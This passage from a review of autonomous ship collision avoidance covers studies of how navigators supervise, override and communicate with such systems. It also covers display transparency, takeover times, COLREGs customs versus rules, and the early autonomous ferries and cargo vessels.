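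The study had only four participants. If they were a random sample of senior officers, the three refusals would give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the share of senior officers who would refuse. There was also no comparison group without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations changed anyone's decision. The choice of boat may also have affected the results. One participant remarked that manoeuvring decisions have greater consequences on large, heavy ships, which respond slowly. Officers might feel a stronger wish to settle matters early on such a ship than on an 8-metre boat that can dodge at the last moment.

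In the questionnaire, the officers rated the explanations useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning. They were less sure that the explanations contained enough information for a decision, and their answers suggested a higher workload. One officer largely ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the plotted path was clear enough. Another expected explanations to save time when several ships were involved. Three of the four wanted to pick the alternative themselves. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

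### Navigators who had a radio and hardly used it

A study of Wärtsilä's advisory system at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg had a working VHF radio and real people on the other ships, both of which the Norwegian study lacked. This was the test in which navigators lost patience with the software when its early suggestions clashed with their own plans. *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) reports what the 19 navigators planned, what they expected of each other and what they did.

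In each run, three navigators on separate simulator bridges controlled the ships Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, which met one another in the same traffic. The three scenarios were set off Anholt, Fehmarn and Halland, and each lasted about 25 minutes in calm weather and good visibility. The groups completed ten runs without the software and eleven with it. Every navigator used the software in some runs, but none did the same scenario both with and without it. Before each run, the navigators had ten minutes to write down their own plan and what they thought the other two ships would do.

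The software looked up to 24 minutes ahead and assumed that the other ships would keep their course and speed. Its first suggestion was the manoeuvre that an autonomous ship would have carried out. In 40 of 55 cases (73%), this was at least roughly what the navigator already planned to do. Weber and colleagues judged that in 11 of 29 cases the navigator had probably dropped his own plan in favour of the software's suggestion.

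The navigators liked having their plans confirmed, and some compared the software to a co-pilot. The function they valued most played a manoeuvre forward in time, although it too assumed that no other ship would turn. They complained that the software analysed traffic only in relation to own ship and did not account for how the other ships might have to avoid each other. They saw thinking about how their own actions would affect others as part of good seamanship, and they all agreed that an algorithm could not have good seamanship.

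The navigators were not very good at predicting what the other ships would do. Of 109 predictions, 48 were right, 19 were roughly right and 42 were wrong. Predicting the software would have been no easier. Its first suggestion for another ship matched the type of manoeuvre the navigator expected in only 56 of 110 cases.

Although the navigators made many wrong predictions, there was so little radio traffic that Weber and colleagues dropped it from their analysis. The wrong predictions never led to an unsafe situation, and in 51 of 58 cases the navigators kept at least roughly to their original plans. If another ship did something unexpected, a slightly larger turn was usually enough.

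Several things may explain why the navigators stayed off the radio. The scenarios left time and room to adjust, and navigators who were steering could respond to a surprise immediately. They may also have been on their best behaviour. Weber and colleagues note that official guidance recommends avoiding the radio, but that officers may not follow it at sea. All 19 navigators were Swedish men, so the result may not apply to crews with other habits.

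The Halland scenario most resembles the encounter in which the Norwegian officers wanted to talk. Alpha was overtaking Charlie, 2.9 miles away, while Bravo approached from the opposite direction, 12.3 miles away. Land to the east limited the ships' room on that side. The software suggested that Alpha turn to port and Bravo turn to starboard. Because the two ships were facing each other, both turns led towards the same side, and the ships might have met again in a crossing encounter if both navigators had followed the advice. The software calculated each suggestion as if the other ship would hold its course.

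Most of the navigators on Alpha seem instead to have counted on Bravo to turn far enough to starboard for Alpha to overtake Charlie on its port side. Weber and colleagues note that this might breach the COLREGs. If the tracks are a reliable guide (there were only seven runs of this scenario), the navigators made an arguable exception to the rules with hardly any radio communication, relying on a shared idea of what a sensible officer would do. This takes no time, but it fails if the other ship doesn't act on the same idea, and a ship steered by this software might not.

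In the interviews, the Gothenburg navigators said that ships should "talk to each other". Aylward and colleagues make clear that the navigators meant the ships' systems should exchange planned routes, which would leave navigators with fewer assumptions to make. Some thought this should be the next step towards more automation. Aylward and colleagues are more cautious, because shared routes help only if ships follow them, and the extra information could complicate simple encounters that the COLREGs already settle.

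In the simulator study *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Baldvinsson put seven experienced navigators in close encounters with another vessel. All seven thought it was breaking the rules, and most had little trust in it. Baldvinsson describes one participant's use of the VHF radio as a unique case, so the other six apparently did not use it. The outcome of that participant's calls may have affected how predictable the other vessel seemed.

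Three of four officers judging a plan on a screen said they wanted contact with the other ship, while navigators who could steer and had a radio rarely used the radio. The encounters were different and none of these studies is large, but the task may explain part of the gap. A supervisor who can only accept or decline a plan cannot make a small correction, and declining a plan in a video has no consequences. Someone who is steering can turn a little further and watch what happens, while making a call takes time and attention.

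### What larger surveys asked

Surveys have reached many more officers, but two on autonomous ships and automation provide little evidence about whether officers want to use the radio. Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel (2022), in *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations*, asked 223 licensed deck officers whether the COLREGs should change for ships with nobody on board. In 18 questions, none about radio contact, the officers compared the original text with a proposed amendment and could also rate the two as equally good. The original text was the most popular answer in 13 of the 18.

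They objected most to amendments that added a specific distance, time or angle, with between 80% and 93% preferring the existing wording. Rule 2 allows a ship to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, and one amendment would have tied this to a CPA of half a mile and a TCPA of six minutes. Many officers commented that the right figure depends on the ship, the weather and the traffic, and some called fixed numbers dangerous. These officers will want to judge awkward encounters case by case, but that does not mean they want to discuss them with the other ship.

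The most popular amendment, with 72% in favour, would require autonomous ships to carry a light of a colour not yet used for anything else. About half of the officers wanted special traffic lanes that autonomous ships would have to use. Many wrote that they wanted to know whether a ship near them had a crew. The light would help an officer thinking of calling, because it would show that nobody on the bridge could answer, although someone ashore might.

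The results may not represent officers in general. Hannaford and colleagues recruited participants through maritime organisations and personal contacts, and the survey took well over an hour on average. Fewer than half of the 562 respondents completed it.

In a Norwegian survey, 1,009 captains and mates wrote about the safety of automation in their own words. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026), researchers Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik sorted the answers into 12 concerns. Several were about keeping people on board and in control, and one was about being able to override the system. None of the 12 was about contact with other ships.

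One respondent did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of more than four metres if it failed to take the bad-weather route that other ships use. A call might resolve this worry about what the other ship will do, but the officer did not ask for one. The absence of radio contact from the list is weak evidence, since a point raised by only a few people would not have been given its own heading. Still, it suggests that officers do not think of the radio first when they consider automation in general. They may want to talk only when they face a particular encounter.

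### Whether contact requires a human voice

An officer might contact another ship to find out what it intends to do, announce a manoeuvre, agree on an exception to the rules, or prompt a vessel that is not giving way. Some of these can be done without speech. Zhang and colleagues observe that conventional crews coordinate quickly by radio, flares or sirens, whereas remote operators often decide without direct contact, which increases the risk of misunderstanding.

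An officer who wants to know what the other ship intends mostly needs information, and ships can exchange planned routes as data, as the Gothenburg navigators requested. The data can arrive before anyone asks, and both people and software can use them. But a route planned in port does not show how an officer will respond to an encounter that has just developed, and a small boat may not transmit a route at all. An officer can fill these gaps by speaking to the other officer, if that officer has already decided what to do. However, the Gothenburg navigators managed even though they were wrong about the other ship in nearly two out of five cases, so the answer may often make little difference.

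Announcing a manoeuvre is even easier, because it does not require an answer. A large, early turn of the kind Rule 8 requires serves as an announcement. Software can also sound the signals in Rule 34 or broadcast a new route. A conversation also confirms that the other officer has understood, which matters most when the manoeuvre is unusual.

An exception to the rules is harder to arrange without a person, because one side has to propose it, the other has to accept, and both must be sure that they are talking to the right ship about the same manoeuvre. In the third encounter that Jose and colleagues presented, own ship would have needed such an agreement with each of two oncoming vessels. If one agreed to an unusual passing and the other turned to starboard under Rule 14, own ship could end up turning into the second vessel's path.

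In principle, ships could exchange the proposal and the answer as data, but both would need compatible equipment, and a person or system on the other ship would need the authority to accept. Until that is common, the practical option is for a person to use VHF radio. The need to reach an agreement is a stronger reason for the three officers to want a human channel than a lack of information alone would be. However, accident investigations show that this use of radio has the most room for error, and an agreement between two officers does not automatically make a breach of the rules lawful. It is also unclear whether the officers needed an exception to the rules, since one of them was content with the plan that followed them.

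To prompt a vessel that is not giving way, a ship needs to get the crew's attention more than it needs to talk with them. Software can sound the Rule 34 signal for doubt about another vessel's actions, which is at least five short and rapid blasts on the whistle. Wärtsilä's system handled the same problem without a signal. If a ship only had to stand on, the system suggested holding course for at least 15 minutes and then manoeuvring if the others had not kept clear. Some navigators found this confusing because they thought a stand-on vessel should get no suggestion at all.

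A voice call can reach an officer who has not noticed the whistle, and the reply may reveal that the other ship has lost its steering and cannot give way. A recorded message could also alert the officer, but handling an unexpected reply takes a person or system that can understand it and change the plan. If nobody replies, the stand-on vessel still has to manoeuvre, with less room than it had before the call.

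## Experiments on displays, warnings and time to take over

The room a ship has left to manoeuvre depends partly on how soon its supervisor understands the encounter. Designers can influence this by choosing what the display shows, when the alert sounds and what the ship does while it waits for the supervisor to respond.

### What the display shows

The students at Storfjord saw little more than a dotted line on a chart. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested whether greater transparency helps. A more transparent display shows more of what the system has detected, what it plans and why. They asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, with two levels of complexity and four of transparency.

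The researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to decide what information to display, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that includes the experiment. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes how they sorted this information into layers. They assumed that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and then how it reached its decision.

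| Layer | What it adds to the radar screen |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track in three steps of six minutes each, whether own ship intends to give way, and its current and next actions |
| Reasoning | The most dangerous ship in red and other relevant ships in orange, the type of encounter, and where own ship has room to manoeuvre |
| Input | A marker and a classification for every target, and the state of the sensors |

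The four levels in the experiment differed in how much of this information the navigators saw, and which kinds. Own ship could turn in any direction in the simpler situations, but in the complex ones an obstacle such as a buoy or another ship ruled out some manoeuvres.

The researchers measured situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is nearby, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. In a head-on encounter, an officer reaches level 1 by seeing the other ship, level 2 by understanding that both ships must turn to starboard, and level 3 by foreseeing how far apart they will pass.

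Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed comprehension whatever the display showed, except at level 2 of situation awareness. There, transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity, and the navigators understood the system's reasoning better even in difficult traffic. But they took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning, so Van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution about showing it where time is short.

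The navigators were asked only to interpret plans, so the experiment did not measure whether they would have overridden the plans that needed it. In each situation, own ship was also in direct conflict with only one ship at a time. The students at Storfjord and the officers in the study of contrastive explanations had most trouble with two ships at once, so the benefit remains unproven for the encounters in which supervisors most often reject a plan.

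Studies outside shipping have found different effects of transparency on response time. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), people defended a simulated base with a team of vehicles and advice from software. With greater transparency, they performed better and their trust was closer to the level the software warranted, but they responded more slowly. Response times did not increase in a similar experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*.

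The effect of transparency may also depend on the kind of automation. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on the control of an industrial plant. Transparency helped operators when the automation handled single components, but no such benefit was found when it carried out whole procedures. A collision avoidance system that detects, plans and steers is more like the automation that carried out whole procedures.

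### Looking ahead and leaving it to the system

After the students at Storfjord asked to see how situations would develop, Madsen and colleagues built displays with labels, diagrams and simulations, and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators.

The researchers measured awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s. The experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the screens and asks participants questions such as where the other ships are and what they are about to do. The answers can be checked against the simulator, so the score does not depend on how well participants think they understood the situation. In *Bridging the gap*, Bury, Khalique and Kaminski (2024) found SAGAT the most effective of several techniques they tried on cadets and junior officers in Liverpool.

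The participants preferred the layers that improved level 3 awareness, the ability to anticipate what will happen next. The navigators in Gothenburg had also valued the function that played a manoeuvre forward. However, the added layers did not improve awareness at every level, and Madsen and colleagues observed a tendency toward passive decision-making. A display that users like can therefore still make them less inclined to work out a manoeuvre themselves.

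### Why fewer interventions can be a bad sign

Whether a supervisor overrides a plan depends on how well they can tell faulty plans from sound ones and on how suspicious a plan must look before they act, and a display can change either of these.

A standard model from the study of perception separates the two. Suppose that every plan gives the supervisor an impression of how wrong it is, expressed as a number. For sound plans the numbers scatter around 0, and for faulty plans around a higher value *d*, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The supervisor intervenes when the number exceeds a threshold *c*. Then

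sensitivity = Φ(*d* − *c*)

specificity = Φ(*c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The supervisor in the earlier calculation, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7, has a *d* of 1.05 and a *c* of 0.52. The table compares three displays over 1,000 alerts, of which 10 come with a faulty plan. The values for the two new displays are invented.

| Display | *d* | *c* | Sensitivity | Specificity | Faulty plans overridden | Sound plans overridden |
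|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 7 | 297 |
| Only more reassuring | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 5 | 157 |
| More reassuring and more informative | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 7 | 157 |

The reassuring display prevents nearly half of the needless interventions, but with it the supervisor also lets two more faulty plans through. The last two rows have 162 and 164 overrides, so a shipowner who counted only overrides would hardly notice the difference between them.

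Explanations are likely to reassure supervisors because they usually consist of reasons in favour of the plan. Contrastive explanations, for example, leave out whatever the alternative does better. If the software has missed a ship, it can still show a tidy track and cite the correct rule for the traffic it has detected. A supervisor could discover the omission from the input layer only by comparing it with the radar or the cameras.

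Some evidence suggests that transparency can also help people catch errors. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment where response times did not increase, the software gave wrong advice in three of every eight missions because the right answer depended on information it didn't have, such as the commander's intentions. The operators performed better with more transparency, but, as at Storfjord, frequent bad advice gave them a reason to stay suspicious. A supervisor who has just heard over the radio what another ship will do also has information that the planner lacks.

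### Taking over a small ferry

Understanding the plan helps a supervisor little if they take control too late. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (2024), Cheng, Veitch and colleagues studied takeovers using a simulation of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre autonomous passenger ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal in Trondheim at 3 knots.

In the test, the ferry detects a boat 40 metres away and slows to a stop to let it pass. This puts the ferry in the path of a second boat, which will hit it unless the operator takes over from the control room ashore. The 32 participants were 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly play computer games. Cheng and colleagues varied five factors:

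- **Experience:** navigator or gamer.
- **Boredom:** 5 or 30 minutes of monitoring before the danger arose.
- **Task complexity:** one ferry in light traffic, or three ferries among 15 boats.
- **Available time:** 20 or 60 seconds from the start of the danger to the collision.
- **Pre-warning:** a request to take over, or none.

The researchers counted it as an error if the operator took over too late, was already too close to a boat when taking over, had no strategy for avoiding the collision or steered too close afterwards. "Too close" meant less than the combined length of the ferry and the boat, about 15 metres. They used interviews to determine whether an operator had a strategy.

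With 60 seconds available, every operator took over before the collision. With 20 seconds, the result depended heavily on the other conditions.

| Took over in time, with 20 seconds available | One ferry | Three ferries |
|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 100% | 75% |
| Without a warning | 75% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues put these shares into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links causes to outcomes and attaches a table of probabilities to each outcome. Fixing one factor updates the probabilities of the others. For an operator with three ferries, the network gives a 31% chance of failing to take over in time. This is the average of four conditions, with failure rates of 25% and 100% in the two with 20 seconds available and 0% in the two with 60 seconds. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If both the takeover and the steering after it fail, it gives a 100% chance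 that the available time was 20 seconds, an 85% chance that the operator had three ferries and a 75% chance that there was no warning.

These figures describe the experiment rather than a real canal, because the network treats each level of a factor as equally likely. They also come from few runs, so a share of 0% or 100% should not be taken literally. The ranking of the factors by their effect on failed takeovers is more believable. Available time had the largest effect, followed by task complexity and pre-warning. However, the complexity effect could be due to the number of ferries or the number of boats, because operators with three ferries also had more boats to watch.

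Boredom had no significant effect on how quickly people took over, but it did affect how close the boats were at takeover and how people steered afterwards. Experience had no significant effect on anything measured. The officers in Japan who considered seagoing experience essential would probably object that driving a slow ferry with a joystick needs little seamanship. With groups of 16, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

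Operators still steered poorly when they had 60 seconds to take over instead of 20. They kept a proper distance from both boats only 25% of the time after a short watch and 33% after a long one. Ten runs ended in a collision before the operator took over, and three ended in a collision afterwards. Those three would have counted as successes in a test that measured only how long the operator took to press the takeover button.

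### Calling an officer to the bridge

The supervisor of a merchant ship usually has more than 60 seconds to take over, but may not be at the controls. In one proposed design, a small crew stays on board and can rest until the system calls them. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, estimated how long such a handover takes by treating today's ships as if they were autonomous. To a captain asleep in a cabin, the ship runs itself until the officer on watch calls for help.

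In a survey of 47 qualified captains, 38 had been called to the bridge in an emergency. The captains estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes for routine calls. Nine captains estimated five minutes for an emergency, and the longest estimate was ten minutes. The estimates had almost no correlation with experience.

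The captains also described their most stressful call, which most often concerned collision avoidance. They recalled needing 3.1 minutes to take charge, out of 8.1 minutes available. They considered the officer's handover effective in 27 of 37 such cases, but the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment effective in only 18. On an autonomous ship with nobody on watch, the person taking over would have only those alarms and messages to rely on.

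A small group of volunteers reported these times from memory, and the times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator in a control room ashore would not make. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on highly automated inland vessels that suggests people already at the controls need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simple scenarios.

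### Alarms that buy time

Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, asks whether designers should allow six seconds or six minutes for a handover. Someone who has followed the encounter from the bridge may need only seconds, while an operator ashore who has been busy with another ship will more likely need minutes. Porathe proposes scheduling operators for periods at different readiness levels, each with a maximum response time, so that the ship could plan around how long its operator might take.

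When an alarm sounds, Porathe's proposed screen shows only what the operator needs to regain an understanding of the situation. A coloured border indicates whether the operator has to act, and an icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge. The screen also shows the weather, the rule that applies and the planned manoeuvre, with a countdown to when the ship will carry it out. Porathe would also let the operator click to select a recommended or alternative action, which the students at Storfjord could not do.

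The screen would draw alternative routes for the other ships as dashed lines. If another ship reported its intentions by radio, the operator could click on the matching route and the system would use it in its planning. The operator could then act on this information without taking over the steering. In the studies so far, supervisors could only accept or reject a plan that ignored such information.

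Porathe has not tested the proposed concept with operators, and its screen depends on the software interpreting the situation correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest also adapting the display to the operator's condition, by estimating workload and attention and then choosing what to explain and when. That might reduce the delay that van de Merwe and colleagues measured, but the display could hide a useful detail if the software estimated the workload wrongly.

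Porathe argues that the system should never simply hand the ship to an unprepared operator. It needs a safe action it can carry out until someone takes over. Christensen and colleagues built such a function for small vessels. An AI model interprets camera images and either chooses a cautious path from a set already checked for open water or holds the vessel in place. The operator can override it at once with a joystick. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds correctly interpreted most of what slower models did.

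Stopping is not always safe. In the *milliAmpere2* experiment, the ferry stopped for one boat, which put it in the path of another. A cargo ship at full speed cannot stop quickly, so it will often have to turn instead.

### A time budget for a head-on encounter

If two ships approach head-on in open water at 15 knots each, they close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. An alert that sounds when they are 6 nautical miles apart leaves 12 minutes before they meet.

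The budget has three items:

- **Notice the alert, understand the scene and take control.** This takes 20 seconds for an operator at the controls, the lower end of what Christensen and colleagues report, or 3 minutes for an officer called to the bridge, from the survey by Wróbel and colleagues.
- **Make a radio call.** Three minutes is an assumption. It allows for finding the ship's name, getting an answer and confirming what each ship will do.
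- **Turn the ship.** One minute is also an assumption, and a large, heavy ship may need more. For simplicity, the ship keeps going straight for that minute and is then on its new course.

If the target vessel holds its course and speed, the distance at which the ships pass follows from a short formula. Let *D* be the distance between them when own ship is on its new course, and θ the angle of the turn. Because both ships have the same speed,

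CPA = *D* × sin(θ/2)

A turn of 60 degrees therefore gives a CPA of half the remaining distance, and a turn of 30 degrees about a quarter.

| Supervisor | Calls first | Minutes used | Distance left (miles) | CPA after 30° turn (miles) | CPA after 60° turn (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the controls | No | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| At the controls | Yes | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Called to the bridge | No | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
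| Called to the bridge | Yes | 7.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Called to the bridge, needs 5 minutes | Yes | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

To pass at 2 miles, the distance the Nautical Institute recommends for the open sea, own ship must be on its new course within 4 minutes, even with a turn of 60 degrees. An officer called to the bridge will have used all 4 minutes before starting a radio call. An operator at the controls has 2 minutes and 40 seconds for a call, slightly less than the assumed length of the conversation.

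If 1 mile is enough, as in restricted waters, the limit for a 60-degree turn is 8 minutes, so even the officer called to the bridge could talk for 4 minutes. But a 60-degree turn is least likely to be possible in restricted waters. For a 30-degree turn, the limit is about 4 minutes and 16 seconds, which leaves that officer about 16 seconds for the call.

Rule 14 requires the target vessel to turn to starboard too, so it should not hold its course. If both ships turn 30 degrees to starboard, they pass at half the remaining distance, which is about 1.3 miles even after the 7 minutes in the fourth row. The delay therefore does most harm when the other ship does nothing, which is also when an officer has most reason to call. A misunderstanding is worse than a delay. If own ship turns 30 degrees to port because its supervisor believes the two ships have agreed on it, and the target vessel turns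 30 degrees to starboard as the rule requires, the CPA is zero. If they were 2.5 miles apart, they would collide in less than six minutes.

The supervisor can call the other ship to confirm a turn without delaying it. If the system starts its turn by default two minutes after the alert, as it could at Storfjord, own ship is on its new course after three minutes with 4.5 miles left. A 60-degree turn then gives a CPA of about 2.3 miles. The supervisor has to hold back the turn only when calling about a different manoeuvre, such as the one the three Norwegian officers preferred.

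The timing of the alert matters more than any other item in the time budget. The planner that Eriksen and colleagues designed for a fast boat labels another vessel a risk 4.5 minutes before the closest approach. If the alert for these two ships came that late, an operator at the controls who called the other ship before turning would be about 150 metres from it by the time the ship was on its new course. With an alert 18 minutes ahead, even the officer summoned to the bridge could call the other ship first and still pass it at 2.8 miles with a 60-degree turn. But the earlier an alert sounds, the more often one of the ships will change course anyway before the danger becomes real. Supervisors would then get more alerts that need no action and more chances to override a sound plan.

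## Records of ships at sea, crewed and autonomous

The other ship's crew decides whether to change course before an encounter becomes dangerous, and crews do not always follow the COLREGs. Traffic records show some of the habits that software and its supervisors have to allow for. Much less information is public about how often supervisors of autonomous vessels take over at sea, and one large ferry contract now gives the operator a financial reason to keep takeovers infrequent.

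### Ferries that give way when they need not

The encounters in the Storfjord experiment came from 1,010 ferry crossings studied in *It's not all about the COLREGs* (Rutledal, Relling and Resnes, 2020), a case study of the risks facing autonomous coastal ferries. The fjord is three to four nautical miles wide where the ferries cross. The ferries leave every half hour, so their captains repeatedly meet ships sailing along the fjord.

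Researchers chose the simulator scenarios because they were difficult, so cases such as the stand-on ferry that gave way to a cruise ship do not show how common departures from the COLREGs are in the other crossings.

*Safe and efficient maneuvering of a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship (MASS)* (Madsen, Aarset and Alsos, 2022) describes these departures as adaptations that mariners make out of good seamanship, either to run their own ship more efficiently or out of courtesy to a ship that manoeuvres less easily. Both motives fit a ferry that meets a cruise ship. Slowing down a little early on may delay the ferry less than holding its course and having to dodge later. The Norwegian Maritime Authority tells people in leisure boats that large ships take so long to stop and turn that they cannot in practice give way to a small vessel that comes too close, even if they act immediately.

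Some of these departures may not be breaches. The duty to hold course and speed begins only when there is a risk of collision, so a ferry is free to slow down before then. But the rules don't specify the distance at which that risk begins, so two researchers could classify the same track differently.

Madsen, Aarset and Alsos estimated how likely a ship is to depart from the rules in a given kind of situation, and they propose using the estimates in collision avoidance systems. Before planning a manoeuvre, the system would find the group of past encounters most like the current one. If the other ship often gave way in those encounters, the system would wait longer before acting. They call this an extended timeframe for AI decision, and expect it to save unnecessary manoeuvres without making the encounter less safe.

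However, waiting leaves less room to manoeuvre. In the earlier crossing example, waiting five minutes before making a 30-degree turn cuts the CPA from about 1.5 miles to 1.1. The system could still make a larger turn, but only if there is space.

Meanwhile, the supervisor would see that the give-way vessel had not yet given way. Some students in the Storfjord experiment were too impatient to wait even two minutes, so a longer wait would probably lead to more overrides unless the display showed the reason for it. The captain of the other ship would have even less information about the wait. If that captain gets nervous and turns, the records will show another case of a ship giving way when it need not, and software that learns from those records would wait longer the next time.

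### Local customs

Observers followed the small passenger ferry *Ole III* in Husøysund, a narrow strait near Tønsberg in Norway. Over 3,152 crossings with other vessels present, they counted 279 incidents in which a vessel departed from the rules or from normal practice, about one for every 11 crossings. The strait is full of private leisure craft, and the observers had expected many breaches. The figure should therefore not be applied to professional crews, but it gives an idea of what an autonomous city ferry would have to handle.

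Rowell (2020), in *The Use of Automatic Identification System Data*, examined AIS tracks from Puget Sound, on the Pacific coast of the United States, where professionally crewed ferries cross cargo ship lanes. The ferries often crossed these lanes at an angle, although the COLREGs call for a crossing as close to 90 degrees as practicable. Ferries also accounted for most of the head-on encounters in which two ships passed starboard to starboard, rather than port to port as Rule 14 prescribes. Ferries between Seattle and Bainbridge Island took longer, slower and less direct routes when they interacted with cargo ships.

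None of this seemed to bring ships dangerously close to each other. Rowell found no close encounters, and ships that passed starboard to starboard were about as far apart as ships that passed port to port. Rowell suggests that strict obedience may be unnecessary there because the ferry captains and the pilots on the cargo ships know each other. This is plausible, but AIS tracks cannot confirm it because they do not record VHF calls. A starboard-to-starboard pass that two captains agreed on by radio leaves the same track as one that both took for granted. To measure how often ships talk before they depart from a rule, researchers would have to match radio recordings to the tracks.

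### When one ship follows the rule and the other the custom

A custom like this works as long as both ships follow it. Suppose own ship is heading north at 12 knots and a ferry is heading south at the same speed, 4 miles ahead and half a mile to starboard. If neither turns, they pass starboard to starboard at half a mile. Each ship can try to widen that gap by turning 30 degrees to starboard, as Rule 14 requires in a head-on encounter, or by following the custom and turning 15 degrees to port. The table gives the CPA for each combination if both ships turn at the same time.

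| | Ferry turns 30° to starboard | Ferry eases 15° to port |
|---|---|---|
| **Own ship turns 30° to starboard** | 1.6 miles | 0.03 miles |
| **Own ship eases 15° to port** | 0.03 miles | 1.5 miles |

Here, the ships are about equally safe whether both follow the rule or both follow the custom, but if one follows the rule and the other the custom, they come within about 50 metres of each other, less than the length of many ferries. A planner that classes the encounter as head-on will always follow the rule, which creates this danger if the ferry captain expects the customary pass.

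Dreyer, in *Safe Vessel Operations* (2023), describes collision avoidance as a coordination game in which navigators on different ships must independently choose strategies that fit together. Dreyer warns that autonomous ships that are "too strict" about the legal reading of the rules might at times make an encounter dangerous. Navigators also face this conflict between convention and law, since they have to follow convention to avoid a collision and the law to avoid prosecution after one.

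A supervisor with years on the route would recognise the danger in the top row and might be right to override the plan. An operator ashore who watches ships in several places might not know the custom, and could approve a manoeuvre that every local captain would find alarming. The operator could also make the opposite mistake and expect a visiting captain to follow an unfamiliar custom. A VHF call would establish which column of the table applies, but it is useful only if it comes before either ship has turned.

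Autonomous ships may also act differently from one another. Simulations for the Swedish Transport Administration found that changing a few parameters in a collision avoidance algorithm changed the actions it chose, so other ships may find autonomous ships hard to predict even when all of them are supposed to follow the COLREGs.

### How fast ships go

Rule 6 requires every ship to proceed at a safe speed so that it can avoid a collision and stop within an appropriate distance. The rule gives no figure but lists factors to consider, starting with visibility, which legal scholars tend to treat as the most important.

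Dreyer (2023) combined AIS data from two Norwegian areas with records of visibility, wind and waves to see whether software could learn safe speeds from the speeds of actual ships. The observed speeds did not match those predicted by the legal reading of safe speed, and ships' behaviour did not reflect the importance that lawyers give to visibility. Software trained on this data may therefore learn speeds that a court would not call safe.

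Dreyer then asked eight Norwegian navigators, two fast-ferry captains and six pilots, how they choose their speed. They said they go at full speed by default and slow down when they no longer feel comfortable and in control. Most seemed to regard visibility of more than a nautical mile as good, and to consider slowing down when it fell below half a mile. In open water without traffic, however, they would keep their normal speed in fog and rely on radar.

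They also disagreed that slower is always safer. Wind and current affect a slow ship more, and below a certain speed the rudder can no longer steer it. Several said that the 5-knot limit in some Norwegian ports is unsafe for many vessels. They preferred to slow down well before reaching a cluster of ships, let the ships disperse and then speed up again. A planner that considers one encounter at a time would have no basis for doing this, and a supervisor used to slowing down early may take over long before the system detects any risk.

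The eight navigators were a convenience sample, and Dreyer, a former watch officer, did the coding alone. The navigators' account nevertheless fits the AIS data and shows why speed records are hard to interpret. A ship may keep up its speed in fog because the navigator judged it safe, or because the company wanted it to arrive on time.

Johansen takes a more optimistic view of such records and presents a method that extracts parameters describing how experienced mariners apply the COLREGs from AIS data for three Norwegian areas. This is close to what Porathe proposed for "early" and "substantial". The method may suit passing distances better than speeds, because two ships that pass well clear of each other have at least achieved the rules' purpose. But a recorded passing distance depends on both ships' actions, and one of the captains may have been unhappy with it.

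### Autonomous vessels at work

Public accounts of autonomous vessels usually identify who can take over, and some give the distance sailed. Records of how often someone took over, and why, are hard to find.

Car ferries provided some of the first examples of autonomous operation in ordinary service. Riviera's *The world's first adaptive ferry transit has been conducted during normal service* reports that *Bastø Fosen VI*, which runs between Horten and Moss on the Oslofjord, made a fully automatic dock-to-dock crossing with passengers and vehicles on board. The ferry kept its full crew. The smaller ferry *Estelle* carried one crew member, who looked after the equipment and could intervene. Vision Systems Design's *Norwegian Maritime Company Develops Autonomous Ferry* reports that staff ashore monitored *Estelle* over a 5G network and had procedures for emergencies.

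*Marit*, an electric cargo vessel, is built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody on board. According to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (2026), it was still waiting for final approval in July 2026 and had two people aboard who could take control. Operators ashore already run *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel that surveys the seabed without a crew on board. Krogness puts the reduction in crew at 75%.

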